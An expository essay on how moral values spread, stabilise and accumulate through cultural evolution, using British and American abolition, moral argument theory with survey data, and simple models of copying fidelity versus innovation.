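# Cultural evolution and the stabilizing of values: can moral innovation survive?

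## The question, and the basic ideas of cultural evolution

Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another. Its modern study began in the 1970s and 1980s, when Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, Marcus Feldman, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted the mathematics of population genetics to ideas and practices that pass between people by imitation, talk and teaching. Researchers have since used the approach to study stone tools, languages, folk tales and first names. Applied to morals, it raises the question of how a society can keep its values stable and still correct them.

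A society that copies its values loosely may lose good ones, because each generation learns them slightly wrong or not at all, but perfect copying with no departures allowed may preserve errors and silences the people who might have pointed them out. A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, asked whether people today would be better off if their culture had frozen in 1500, when most people would have recoiled from women voting and owning land. The example is a good argument against freezing, but it also shows how hard the judgement is, since people in 1500 would have counted those changes as losses and we can't know how people in 2500 will see ours. The problem has become more pressing in practice because of the prospect of value lock-in, in which powerful actors, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, confine the future to a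 much narrower range of values than was possible before.

### Culture, values and norms

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines culture as "any socially learned information". This definition is deliberately broad. It includes both a method of baking bread and the belief that theft is wrong, if people learned them from others rather than inheriting them genetically or working them out alone.

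A value is a lasting view of what is good, right or worth pursuing, and one person can hold a value that nobody else shares. A norm is a shared rule of conduct that others expect one to follow and may enforce. *Cultural evolution* (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field's theoretical problems, makes much the same distinction between the rules a group enforces and the preferences of its members. People's values can differ from their society's norms for a long time. In Britain, for example, many people thought slavery wrong well before anyone organised against it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, compares them to people who believe that eating animals is cruel but eat them anyway. Brown thinks people seldom mobilise around what they believe is right, and more often find a justification for leaving things as they are.

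### How opposition to slavery spread

*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) defines evolution as the process by which the frequencies of variants in a population change. A variant is one of several alternatives that people might hold or practise. In eighteenth-century Britain, the variants included untroubled acceptance of the slave trade, private unease about it, refusal to take part in it, and the demand that Parliament end it. To explain how that demand became common, we have to explain where it came from (variation), how it passed from person to person (transmission) and why people increasingly adopted it over the alternatives (selection).

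People in many civilisations questioned slavery, but no enduring or successful moral campaign against it existed before the British one, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours' summary of Brown's argument. A moral innovation is a value, norm or moral argument that a population did not previously hold or practise. By that definition, the innovation of the 1780s was more the norm that a decent person must help to abolish slavery than the thought that slavery is wrong. This norm came largely from the Quakers, a Protestant group whose members had owned slaves in the Americas. Brown points out that the Quakers never developed a theological orthodoxy and made more room for dissenters than other denominations did, so purists who began to call slaveholding un-Quaker could win the argument. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that nine of the twelve founders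 of the society that began the national campaign in 1787 were Quakers.

The demand then spread quickly. In 1788 a petition from Manchester had 11,000 signatures, about a fifth of the town's population. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* describes how the campaigner Thomas Clarkson toured the country between 1788 and 1794 to organise more petitions, while planters, merchants and ship owners petitioned against abolition. Parliament received 519 abolitionist petitions in 1792, 185 of them from Scotland, according to the National Library of Scotland. Campaigners also used pamphlets, poems, sermons and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) notes that a conservative backlash against the French Revolution halted the movement for a time. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and passed the act against slavery itself in 1833, a year in which an estimated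 fifth of British men over fifteen signed a petition.

Figueroa and Fouka attribute much of this variant's gain on the others to the Industrial Revolution. Across 9,134 parishes, they find that industrialising places sent more antislavery petitions. On a surviving Manchester petition of 1806, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and signed earlier than people in other occupations. Manufacturers had little money in slavery and growing power to act on their views. But income does not explain everything. About 30 per cent of members of Parliament with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, against 7 per cent of those with noble titles, so if only money had mattered, merchants should have resisted abolition harder than nobles. They did not. Figueroa and Fouka explain the rest by values, because industrialist members used more words about harm and fairness in their speeches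 than aristocrats did. This evidence is weaker, since it comes from counting words with a dictionary built on present-day English.

A value that spreads through this kind of selection is not necessarily better than its rivals, and it can spread without persuasion. Brown argues that other countries gave up the slave trade because of Britain's example or under British diplomatic and military pressure, and that without such pressure slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

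Some changes in values may involve little copying. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* separates transmitted culture, which people learn from others, from evoked culture, in which similar circumstances prompt similar responses in people without any contact between them. The standard example is family size, which fell from about six children per woman to two in countries as different as Iran and Korea as they grew richer. A sceptic could likewise argue that factory-town conditions produced antislavery opinion independently in each of the industrial parishes. The map of petitions would look much the same either way, but the campaign's recorded use of a travelling organiser and large amounts of print favours transmission.

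### Routes and biases

People learn values from their parents (vertical transmission), from other members of the older generation, such as teachers and clergy (oblique transmission), and from their peers (horizontal transmission). Horizontal transmission produces faster change, since a parent's influence works on the timescale of a generation, while a neighbour can pass on an argument within a day. The British campaign against the slave trade needed this faster route because Manchester's petitioners of 1788 were mostly adults whose upbringing was long over. They also included women, who were shut out of formal politics but made up 68 of the first 302 subscribers to abolition in the city, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *British citizens campaign for the abolition of the slave trade, 1787-1807*.

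Adults do change their values, though slowly. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed participants in German surveys from 1999 to 2017. Their rank order barely changed, so someone who valued tradition more than others did at the start tended to still do so at the end. Yet about 45 per cent of the variation in the values measured came from change within individuals.

Institutions also pass on values. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes how schools, courts and journals retain some cultural variants by making rules that filter, amplify and authorise them, and how writing preserves content that speech would alter. An institution can teach the same text to thousands of people and outlive all of them. Institutions preserve bad values as readily as good ones. Law, religion and commerce supported slavery for centuries before they helped to end it.

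Learners rarely copy at random along any of these routes. Researchers call the regular departures from random copying "transmission biases", a statistical term that implies no fault. Conformity is the tendency to copy the majority more often than its share alone would predict. If 60 per cent of a village holds a view, a random copier adopts it 60 per cent of the time, and a conformist adopts it more often. This works against a moral innovation, because a view held by 1 per cent of people is copied less than 1 per cent of the time. Conformity can also keep neighbouring groups different from each other for a long time. But participation in a campaign can grow without conformity. In Figueroa and Fouka's model, joining becomes easier as others join, so even people who have no preference for agreeing with the majority become more likely to take part.

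Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people of high standing, sometimes in matters unrelated to their success. Historians have suggested that antislavery views spread this way from British industrialists to shopkeepers and factory workers. Figueroa and Fouka mention this idea but do not test it.

Content biases favour some ideas for their content. Emotionally charged material has an advantage, and the abolitionists used it. Their widely copied diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with 454 people packed into the hold, made, in Clarkson's words, "an instantaneous impression of horror". A vivid falsehood would have had the same advantage. Jansson adds that people judge a claim by its content when they can, and by its source when they lack the experience or knowledge to assess it. Few Britons had seen the inside of a slave ship, and the diagram gave them something they could judge for themselves.

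### Four meanings of "stable values"

People who want values to be stable may want any of four things: that values are copied accurately, that few new variants arise, that few people adopt the new variants, or that departures are punished.

Accuracy means copying fidelity, or how closely a learner reproduces what a model (the person or system one learns from) holds or does. Fidelity is hard to measure because culture, unlike genetics, has no natural unit for comparing copy and original. In an example that Nichols and colleagues borrow from the philosophers Tim Lewens and Andrew Buskell, Andrew sings a line and Tim copies him, but it is unclear whether Tim must match the melody, the key, the words and the feeling. The difficulty is worse for morals. Brown says that nearly all the abolitionists believed in some form of racial inferiority, so someone today who condemns slavery because all races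 are equal has copied their conclusion faithfully but rejected much of their outlook. Anyone who claims that a society has preserved a value therefore has to specify the level of detail.

Bentley and colleagues define the innovation rate as the number of new variants per individual per time step, so three new variants among fifteen people in one step give a rate of 0.2. New variants may come from deliberate design, from recombining old ideas or from mistakes in copying. Poor copying fidelity can therefore raise the innovation rate, but the two are different quantities, because a society whose members copy perfectly may still contain inventors.

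Openness is the probability that someone who meets a new variant is willing to adopt it. Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009), in *Cultural evolution and individual development of openness and conservatism*, measure an individual's openness as the chance of copying another randomly chosen member of the population, and a group's openness as the average across its members. In their simulation, openness is separate from the chance that a trait is transmitted once copying begins and from the chance that a trait changes spontaneously. A population in the model can therefore be nearly closed to new variants while they keep appearing in it.

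Punishment changes how people behave, but it may not change what they believe. Hanson gives the example of murder, which norms and laws suppress so strongly that it could not become common even if it were advantageous. Nichols and colleagues distinguish intrinsic motives for obeying a norm from instrumental ones. A driver may keep to the speed limit because speeding endangers others, or only to avoid the fine. When people obey mostly for instrumental reasons, a norm can seem secure even as belief in it declines. Penalties can also protect new values. The Quakers expelled members who traded in slaves when the norm against slave trading was still quite new.

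An example with invented numbers shows why the separation matters. In a town of 1,000 people where each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of proposing a new moral view, about one new view appears each year. If a hundred people hear it and openness is 0.2, twenty of them adopt it. If fidelity is 0.9, eighteen of those twenty end up with the view its author meant and two with a garbled version.

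If openness falls to a tenth, one new view still appears each year, but it persuades two people instead of twenty, which makes about 200 conversions in a century. If the innovation rate falls to a tenth instead, one view appears every ten years and persuades twenty people, which also makes about 200. An observer who counted only changes of mind would call the two towns equally stable. But the closed town has a hundred proposals that could spread if people became more willing to listen, and the uninventive town has ten. If only fidelity falls, to 0.5, twenty people still change their minds each year, but half of them come away with a view that nobody proposed. Under harsh punishment, the twenty might be persuaded but keep quiet, so the next hundred never hear the argument.

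Values can also change without anyone intending it, and "drift" can mean two different things. Neutral drift is random change in how common each variant is, caused only by whom people happen to copy in a finite population. Maladaptive drift is Hanson's worry, in Overcoming Bias' *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, that shared norms change faster than selection among cultures can correct them, even when activists deliberately drive each change.

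### From tools to morals

Researchers built most of these models to explain skills, tools and other traits that are easy to count, so applying any of their results to values needs a separate argument. Bentley and colleagues tested random copying on American first names, Neolithic pottery motifs and patent citations, partly because people reproduce these accurately and novelties are obvious. Even for such traits, researchers can't safely infer random copying from the statistics alone. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) found that baby names rise and fall almost entirely through deterministic forces, although the resulting statistics resemble those of pure drift.

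Hanson expects trouble with morals in particular, because it is hard to tell which ones work. Someone who wants to catch more fish can copy the methods of whoever catches the most. But the consequences of a norm about marriage or honour may take generations to appear and are hard to trace to the norm, so people copy whoever seems successful overall. Hanson also argues that abstract values are harder to copy than specific practices, since learners must infer them from behaviour and each infers something a little different. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because errors can cancel out when a learner draws on many independent examples, as Hanson grants, and writing fixes the wording of a principle, though not how later readers interpret it.

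The standard models leave out other things that matter for morals. Nichols and colleagues point out that many of them give imitation a large role and neglect coercion and institutions. Such models could not explain how abolition spread under British naval power. Jansson objects that most models follow one trait at a time, whereas beliefs come in packages whose parts support each other. Brown's abolitionists are a good example, since almost all of them had some other religious, political or personal purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition.

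The differences between tools and morals don't justify discarding the models. In Sudan, researchers put arguments against female genital cutting into specially made television dramas, and viewers' attitudes towards uncut girls improved substantially. This is an example of social learning of a moral attitude under controlled conditions. But the study covered only one step of transmission, from screen to viewer, and most of the models' predictions depend on what happens over many steps.

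## Whether moral change accumulates

As people repeatedly pass on values, those values may merely shift, or they may build on earlier ones, as tools and sciences do. Holding values steady would do little harm if they only change as fashions do, but it could do a great deal of harm if they are still improving.

Change is directional when a view keeps gaining or losing support over a long period. It is cumulative when people retain earlier changes and improve on them, until they have something that no single person or generation could have produced. Moral progress is change for the better by some stated standard. A change can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, found that people in sixteen countries had become more willing to accept people keeping money they find. That change is directional,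 but few would call it progress. A secret police force can refine its methods over generations, which is cumulative change but not moral progress. A village that gives up one cruel custom and then changes nothing for 300 years has made progress, but it has not built on that change.

### Abolition and civil rights as a test case

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, set four core criteria. Someone must change a behaviour or its product, others must learn the change socially, the change must improve performance, and these steps must repeat so that one improvement follows another. These criteria are fairly easy to meet, and homing pigeons meet them. In one experiment, a bird that knew a route flew it with a naive partner, and the experimenters then kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one. After five generations, the pairs flew shorter routes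 than birds that had flown alone or with the same partner throughout. Meerkat pups that learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs do not meet the criteria, because the habit spreads and then stays the same. Similarly, a moral view that spreads to everyone does not meet them unless people then build on it.

The American history of abolition and civil rights is long enough to test whether moral change accumulates. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. In 1868 the Fourteenth promised citizenship and equal protection, and in 1870 the Fifteenth barred states from denying the vote because of race. Southern states then kept much of this from being enforced for most of a century, until the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954 and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

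New norms plainly appeared in this history, and people learned them from one another. Repetition is a little harder to establish. Later steps did depend on earlier ones, since the lawyers of 1954 argued from the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868. Mesoudi and Thornton call this functional dependence, one of several extended criteria that researchers have observed in humans but not in other animals. Another is exaptation, putting an old trait to a new use, as the Supreme Court did in 2015 when it relied on the same amendment to protect same-sex marriage. But cumulative culture is usually pictured as a ratchet, which does not slip back, and black Southerners largely lost the vote after gaining it. Mesoudi and Thornton allow for long periods without change but say little about reversals. A defender could reply that the amendments survived on paper, so campaigners in the 1950s did not have to win them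 again.

The requirement of improvement is the hardest to apply to moral change. Mesoudi and Thornton define performance by what people desire or try to maximise in a trait, such as the sharpness of a blade or the attractiveness of a style of dress. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* examines whether changing tastes in the arts can meet this requirement. The question is harder for morals. Someone who dislikes a new knife can still agree that it cuts better, but people who learn that slavery is wrong also acquire the standard by which abolition counts as an improvement. A slaveholder in 1800 would have judged the same change a loss. If each generation judges by its own standards, almost any lasting moral change will count as an improvement.

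We can avoid this by choosing a standard that stays fixed, such as how freely people can leave an employer, vote and bring a case to court. By that standard, the United States improved in the 1860s, then got worse for black Southerners, and improved again in the 1960s. But choosing the standard is a moral judgement, and we can't derive it from the study of cultural evolution.

The idea that slavery is wrong occurred to people in many civilisations, so it hardly needed generations to develop, but the law, precedent and organisation that made it effective did. As a rough test of accumulation, Mesoudi and Thornton suggest asking whether a trait becomes harder for newcomers to acquire as it develops, as calculus is harder than arithmetic. Equality before the law is no harder to grasp today than it was in 1868, while American civil rights law is much harder. On this evidence, the case for accumulation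 is good for moral institutions but weak for moral ideas. A sceptic could also cite *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, which attributes the unparalleled complexity of human culture to people's use of ever more natural phenomena, since moral thought has no obvious equivalent of discovering electricity.

### Moral argument theory

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed moral argument theory in 2015 to explain why public opinion on moral questions tends to become more liberal. They start from an observation in moral psychology that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with almost everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity carry weight mainly with moral conservatives. People also agree, whatever their own opinion, on which arguments fit which position. Both supporters and opponents of gay marriage, for example, can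 usually see that the case for it rests on fairness and liberty and the case against it on purity and authority.

A position has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support its opposite. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, measured this by asking people to tick the arguments that could justify each side. They counted violence separately from harm, which gave four kinds of widely accepted argument. If someone ticks two of the four for "yes" and one for "no", the advantage of "yes" is 0.5 minus 0.25, or 0.25.

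In the published model, liberals change their views first. A liberal who hears the other side is more likely to switch towards the advantaged position than away from it. Conservatives are equally likely to switch in either direction, so they tend to adopt the views they hear most often. As liberals switch to the advantaged position, conservatives hear it more often and gradually follow.

A simplified version with two constant rates makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that each year a fraction *a* of the people who do not hold a position adopt it, and a fraction *b* of the people who hold it give it up. If *p* is the share who hold it, the position gains *a*(1 − *p*) and loses *bp*. The share stops moving when gains equal losses, which happens at

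*p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If 3 per cent of the people who don't hold a view adopt it each year, and 1 per cent of those who hold it give it up, the equilibrium share is 0.03/0.04, or 75 per cent. If 20 per cent hold the view at the start, it gains 2.4 percentage points and loses 0.2 in the first year. The gap between the current share and the equilibrium shrinks by 4 per cent a year, so after 20 years the share is 0.75 − 0.55 × 0.96²⁰, or about 51 per cent. If the share started at 90 per cent, it would fall towards 75 per cent.

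At the equilibrium, 1.5 per cent of the population still change their minds every year, but half move in each direction, so the polls stay the same. Stable polls are therefore poor evidence that people have stopped listening to one another.

Assuming constant rates of switching is misleading in two ways. In the published model, people switch only after meeting an argument for the other side, so the disadvantaged view loses advocates as it shrinks, and the advantaged view eventually approaches 100 per cent. A new view also spreads slowly at first, because few people argue for it. If everyone were a liberal, its growth would be proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 25 times larger when half the population holds the view than when 1 per cent does. With constant rates, 3 per cent of people would convert each year even if nobody had yet thought of the view.

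Neither version describes accumulation, because Eriksson and Strimling treat the arguments as fixed, so opinion on each issue moves towards a limit and stays there. Moral change can then continue only if someone raises a new issue or finds a new argument, and the theory does not explain where those come from.

### How well the theory has done

The first large test, published in 2019, used American polling data. According to the magazine Nautilus, it covered 74 moral issues from 1972 to 2016 and found that the speed at which opinion liberalised depended largely on how much better arguments about harm and fairness supported one side than the other. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues used this finding to explain why American opinion changed dramatically on gay rights but barely on abortion.

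A theory fitted to old polls may only describe them, so forecasts are a better test. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) made predictions for the 2020 round of the main American social survey before its release, and for later years up to 2030. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling judge the forecasts from one survey round to the next to be accurate. They also checked whether discussion has the effect the theory requires. In two American surveys with about 22,000 respondents in total, liberals who discussed politics more often held more liberal moral opinions, especially where the argument advantage was large. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference. This fits the theory, but people who already hold firm liberal views may enjoy discussing politics more.

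In a 2025 study, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues tested the theory beyond America and Britain. They estimated how opinion on 33 issues had changed in 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s, and asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments fitted which positions. In their preregistered analyses, the correlation between argument advantage and the rate of change was 0.87 for ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen in another. With all the data it was 0.63. An advantage in arguments from loyalty, authority and purity was associated with change in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.65. Opinion also changed faster in societies that rely more on harm and fairness.

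A correlation of 0.63 allows many exceptions. The table shows eight of the 33 issues and gives change as the factor by which the odds of agreeing were multiplied each decade. A factor of 1.90 would raise agreement from 20 per cent to about 32 per cent in a decade.

| Position | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.79 |
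| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.43 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.70 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | × 1.27 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | × 0.78 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | × 1.40 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.15 |

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the failure on immigrants' rights and suggest that rising migration changed the question people thought they were answering. That is reasonable, but it means that events can outweigh arguments. The result on beating children is also awkward for their account, because the argument that it causes harm is so direct. The researchers also measured the arguments after most of the change had happened, and a position may seem easier to justify because it has already won. Close agreement between people of different ages and countries makes this less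 likely to be the whole explanation.

Everyday manners have changed much less. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms, each pairing one of fifteen behaviours with one of ten settings, such as singing in a library or flirting at a funeral. For 22 societies, they could compare the answers with ratings from 2000 to 2003. The overall shift towards permissiveness was only about 0.03 of a point on a six-point scale of appropriateness. Ratings of some behaviours changed more, and in the same direction almost everywhere. The rating for crying rose by 0.56 of a point, with increases in all 22 societies, while the rating for flirting fell by 0.34.

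The researchers had correctly predicted less tolerance for inconsiderate behaviour. They had also predicted more tolerance for vulgar behaviour but found less, and afterwards suggested that people increasingly see vulgarity as a harm to others. The theory becomes harder to refute if a purity concern can be reclassified as a harm concern after the results are in. The samples were also young and recruited by convenience, and measurements at two points in time can't show whether a change was steady.

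### What else could explain the direction

Hanson accepts that attitudes have moved consistently for a few centuries, but denies that this is learning. In Overcoming Bias' *Most Progress Not In Morals*, he compares norms to walking. People still walk, and now do it with better boots on better roads, but nearly all the gains in transport came from boats, horses and engines. Norms are likewise among the oldest human institutions and still indispensable in families and small groups, while most gains in social organisation came from newer institutions. He thinks it more plausible that human attitudes naturally vary with wealth than that, after a million years, "we suddenly learned how to learn about norms". If so, modern values are a response to being rich and could reverse if people became poor. (His separate worry that norms drift into harm concerns whether such responses are still good for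 us.)

Wealth could well explain why opinion moves in a liberal direction, but not why it moved so much faster on homosexuality than on abortion in the same countries over the same years. Argument advantage explains that difference better. The two explanations are compatible, since prosperity might make people more receptive to arguments about harm and liberty. In the everyday-norms survey, the differences between societies remained after controlling for income per head, but that comparison is of different countries at one time and can't show what would happen if a country became poorer.

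In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell agree with Hanson that values depend on conditions, but they do think moral progress has occurred. They argue that people evolved to become suspicious of outsiders when their surroundings signal threat, and to extend moral concern more widely when they feel safe. They call inclusive morality a luxury good because it is widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. On their view, a society may not keep its moral gains. Harsh conditions could erode them, and so could propaganda that creates a false sense of threat, even while people are still rich.

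Buchanan and Powell also describe moral progress that consists of removing norms. Many people once thought it wrong to lend at interest, have sex before marriage or refuse to die for king and country. Buchanan and Powell call such rules "surplus moral constraints" and explain how they could survive without ever having been right. Some rules mark who belongs to the group. Others may work like parade-ground drill, which is useless in battle but trains soldiers to obey. Because a norm can help a group survive and still be unjustified, evolutionary success is poor evidence of moral validity. This matters for Mesoudi and Thornton's third criterion, in which performance is a proxy for genetic or cultural fitness. A norm against trusting foreigners might meet that criterion for centuries. Buchanan and Powell openly assume a liberal standpoint in deciding which constraints are surplus, and a conservative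 would choose different ones.

The anthropologist Manvir Singh's theory of subjective selection seeks to explain why distant societies develop similar practices, such as lullabies and healing rituals. People keep and adapt whatever they think serves their goals, and since they share many goals, their cultures converge. One critic objected in 2026 that the theory cannot explain moral progress, because wider moral status and milder punishments went against narrow self-interest and required empathy, reflection and supportive institutions. British abolition gives the critic some support. Manchester's mills spun slave-grown cotton, and merchants sold the town's cloth into the African and West Indian trades, yet many of its manufacturers signed petitions against the slave trade. Abolition best served the goals of enslaved people, who had very little power over which practices survived in British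 culture.

Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, makes the boldest case for accumulation. He argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, though it has no final goal and bad periods remain possible. New scientific findings discredit prejudices, social movements win rights, and people who try new ways of living show others that the old rules were unnecessary. Institutions then store the results, so a society's "moral capital" builds up even though individuals are no wiser than their grandparents. This fits the American case well, since constitutional text outlasted the public will to enforce it. In the two-rate model, Sauer needs only *a* to exceed *b*, so he can accept many individual defections and setbacks. But law and custom also stored slavery for centuries, so his theory depends on the claim that the filters through which norms pass favour good ones, which is much easier to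 illustrate than to measure.

Most of these accounts allow that argument can cause moral change, but *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) disputes the evidence for this. It mainly criticizes the theory of the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who hold that people made morality more inclusive by noticing that they were treating like cases differently. In the experiments they rely on, people judged imaginary dilemmas about killing one person to save five. Changing the order of the dilemmas moved answers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than a defender of slavery coming to oppose it. The historical evidence is also weak, because better information and better morals could have arrived in the same century but in different people, in the reverse order, or through a common cause such as prosperity. Public arguments might even follow a change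 of opinion, if speakers join a cause that is already winning.

According to the critique, nobody knows whether reasoning has an effect. The critique also concerns reasoning as a direct cause, where large numbers of people think their way to a new view. A few people might instead reason their way there and the rest follow through prestige or conformity. Moral argument theory requires only that an argument occasionally persuades someone, whether by logic or by feeling. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine issues and found, as expected, that arguments about care and fairness could sway everybody, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity could sway conservatives. This supports the mechanism over the length of an experiment. But in the worked example above, only 3 per cent of those who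 disagree change their minds in a year, which in a sample of 375 would be about eleven people. An effect large enough to transform a society in a generation could be too small for a typical experiment to detect, and nobody has followed people for long enough to learn whether such conversions last.

### What it would mean to halt cumulative moral change

By Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria, a society halts cumulative change when it stops any one of the steps, even if it keeps everything it has gained. A country that enforced its present civil rights law perfectly but allowed no amendments would halt cumulative change in this way. It would also miss improvements that depend on changes it had not yet made.

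If moral argument theory is right, a halt in moral innovation might be hard to notice. Suppose a government banned all new moral arguments but let people go on discussing the old ones. Support for a view held by 20 per cent would still rise to 51 per cent in twenty years and later approach 75 per cent, so polls would show moral change for a generation after new arguments had stopped. If the government banned all persuasion instead, support would stay near 20 per cent, apart from changes between generations.

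Hanson would say that freezing norms would halt little cumulative change. It would stop people from adjusting their norms as they became richer or poorer, but he would worry more about a ban on new institutions. If Singh is right, a freeze would have to be enforced indefinitely, since people would keep reinventing whatever suited their goals. For Buchanan and Powell, a freeze could protect inclusive norms from the next war or depression, but it would also preserve every surplus constraint that nobody has yet recognised as one. Under Sauer's theory, a society could leave its citizens free to think and speak and still end moral accumulation by making its laws and constitution impossible to revise. And if the 2024 critique is right about how little we know, a government that silenced moral debate could not tell whether it had stopped the main cause of moral change or a minor one.

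## How copying fidelity and innovation trade off

A society that copies its values more accurately might seem bound to produce fewer new ones. Whether it does depends on where the new ones come from. A toy model, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows why. Suppose that each trait in a culture, such as a norm or a technique, survives from one generation to the next with probability *f*, and that *m* new traits arrive in each generation. The stock of traits stops growing when losses equal arrivals, which happens at

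*S*\* = *m* / (1 − *f*).

With two new traits per generation, the stock settles at 20 if *f* is 0.9 and at 200 if *f* is 0.99. Both cultures innovate at the same rate, but a trait lasts ten generations on average in the first and a hundred in the second, so the second accumulates many more. The gap grows slowly. If both cultures started with no traits, they would have about 13 and 19 after ten generations.

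If new traits come only from mistakes, with each generation trying to learn *c* traits and every failed copy becoming a new variant, then *m* = *c*(1 − *f*). The stock stays at *c* however accurate the copying is, but turnover falls as *f* rises. With *c* at 20, raising *f* from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the supply from two new variants per generation to one every five generations, and raising it to 1 cuts the supply to zero.

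Real cultures presumably get new traits from both inventors and copying errors. If inventors supply one new trait per generation and errors supply 10(1 − *f*), there is still a tradeoff, but it is mild. The same rise in fidelity cuts innovation from 2 to 1.1 traits per generation, while the stock of traits grows from 20 to 110.

### Why retention matters so much

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated several kinds of innovation separately. Each simulated group starts with two of the ten "seed" traits that people can invent from scratch. At each of 5,000 steps, the group gains another seed trait (novel invention), joins two of its traits into a new one (combination), produces a changed version of a trait (modification) or loses a trait. Each trait has a utility, or level of usefulness, and less useful traits are more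 likely to be lost. A combination has the utility of its better part and a modification has that of the trait it alters, in both cases plus or minus a small random amount.

Lewis and Laland did not simulate copying itself. They used the loss rate as a stand-in, because accurate copying makes traits last longer. They varied the share of events that were losses from 0.2 to 0.7 and scored each culture on the number, complexity and usefulness of its traits. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75 per cent of the variance in this score, combination 30 per cent and modification 10 per cent, while novel invention had no significant effect. (The percentages overlap because the four probabilities had to sum to one, so changing one meant changing others.)

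A trait has to last before anyone can improve it or combine it with another, so losing traits limits later innovation. Combination matters too, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of traits. Ten seed traits allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, whereas invention from scratch can add only ten traits.

Some of the result follows from how the simulations were set up. Cumulative culture developed only when losses made up half of all events or fewer, with a large jump as that share fell from 0.5 to 0.4. But the number of traits must fall if more than half of all events remove one. Lower losses also left more room for creative events. Lewis and Laland anticipated this second problem and ran further simulations in which the four rates varied independently. Loss was still the most important factor, but modification now mattered more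 than combination, and the interaction between those two mattered more than either alone. The finding about fidelity is therefore more robust than the one about combination.

Other models also have thresholds. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulates how brains and social learning evolve together. In the simulation, cumulative culture evolves under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeds 0.85, if social learning is already widespread. If most individuals start by learning alone, the threshold is close to 1. These numbers measure different things in different models, and none of them is an estimate of how accurately a society has to copy its morals.

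Copying doesn't have to be perfect, however. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, simulated chains of learners estimating three proportions whose true values were 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Each learner makes one observation and passes its beliefs to the next through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. Above about ten bits, the chains did nearly as well as with perfect communication. Between roughly seven and ten, they often improved for some generations and then stalled. Below seven, later generations did worse than the first. Poor channels gave learners firm but wrong starting beliefs, so they needed more evidence to correct their estimates than learners starting with no beliefs would have. A garbled moral tradition could do similar damage. But each simulated learner gets true evidence about the proportions, while people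 have no comparably direct evidence about which norms are right.

High retention also protects bad traits. When modification was frequent and loss rare, Lewis and Laland's groups filled up with variants of little use. In the toy model, if a quarter of new norms are harmful and people retain them as faithfully as the good ones, a quarter of the stock will be harmful at any level of fidelity, whether that is 5 norms out of 20 or 50 out of 200. If harmful norms instead survive with probability 0.9 and good ones with probability 0.99, the culture ends up with 150 good norms and only 5 harmful ones. So accurate copying does the most good where people can tell which norms to drop. Hanson thinks it is hard to tell this for morals.

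### When accurate copying evolves

In *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, Montrey and Shultz (2020) found that accurate copying evolves where individuals discover a lot for themselves, though we might expect the reverse if copying were a substitute for discovery. They modelled a population of individuals who learn only for themselves and asked whether a rare copier would do better. Each individual estimates several quantities, such as the best length, diameter and centre of gravity for a spear. Individual learners start with an intuition about each quantity and correct it through observations, which take time and effort. Low-fidelity copiers infer other people's estimates from their behaviour, and drift partway back towards their own intuitions. High-fidelity copiers acquire the estimates intact.

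Because high-fidelity copiers end up with the same knowledge as everyone else, high-fidelity copying spreads whenever it takes less effort than learning alone. Montrey and Shultz derive six conditions that favour it: low-effort copying, low-effort individual learning, complex traits, frequent individual learning, hard problems and flexible behaviour. The second condition helps because when individual learning takes a lot of effort, people do little of it and know little worth copying. This is surprising, since low-effort individual learning also reduces the effort a copier saves. If an intuition counts as much as twelve observations, low-fidelity copying is most likely to evolve where individuals make four observations of their own per quantity, and high-fidelity copying where they make twelve.

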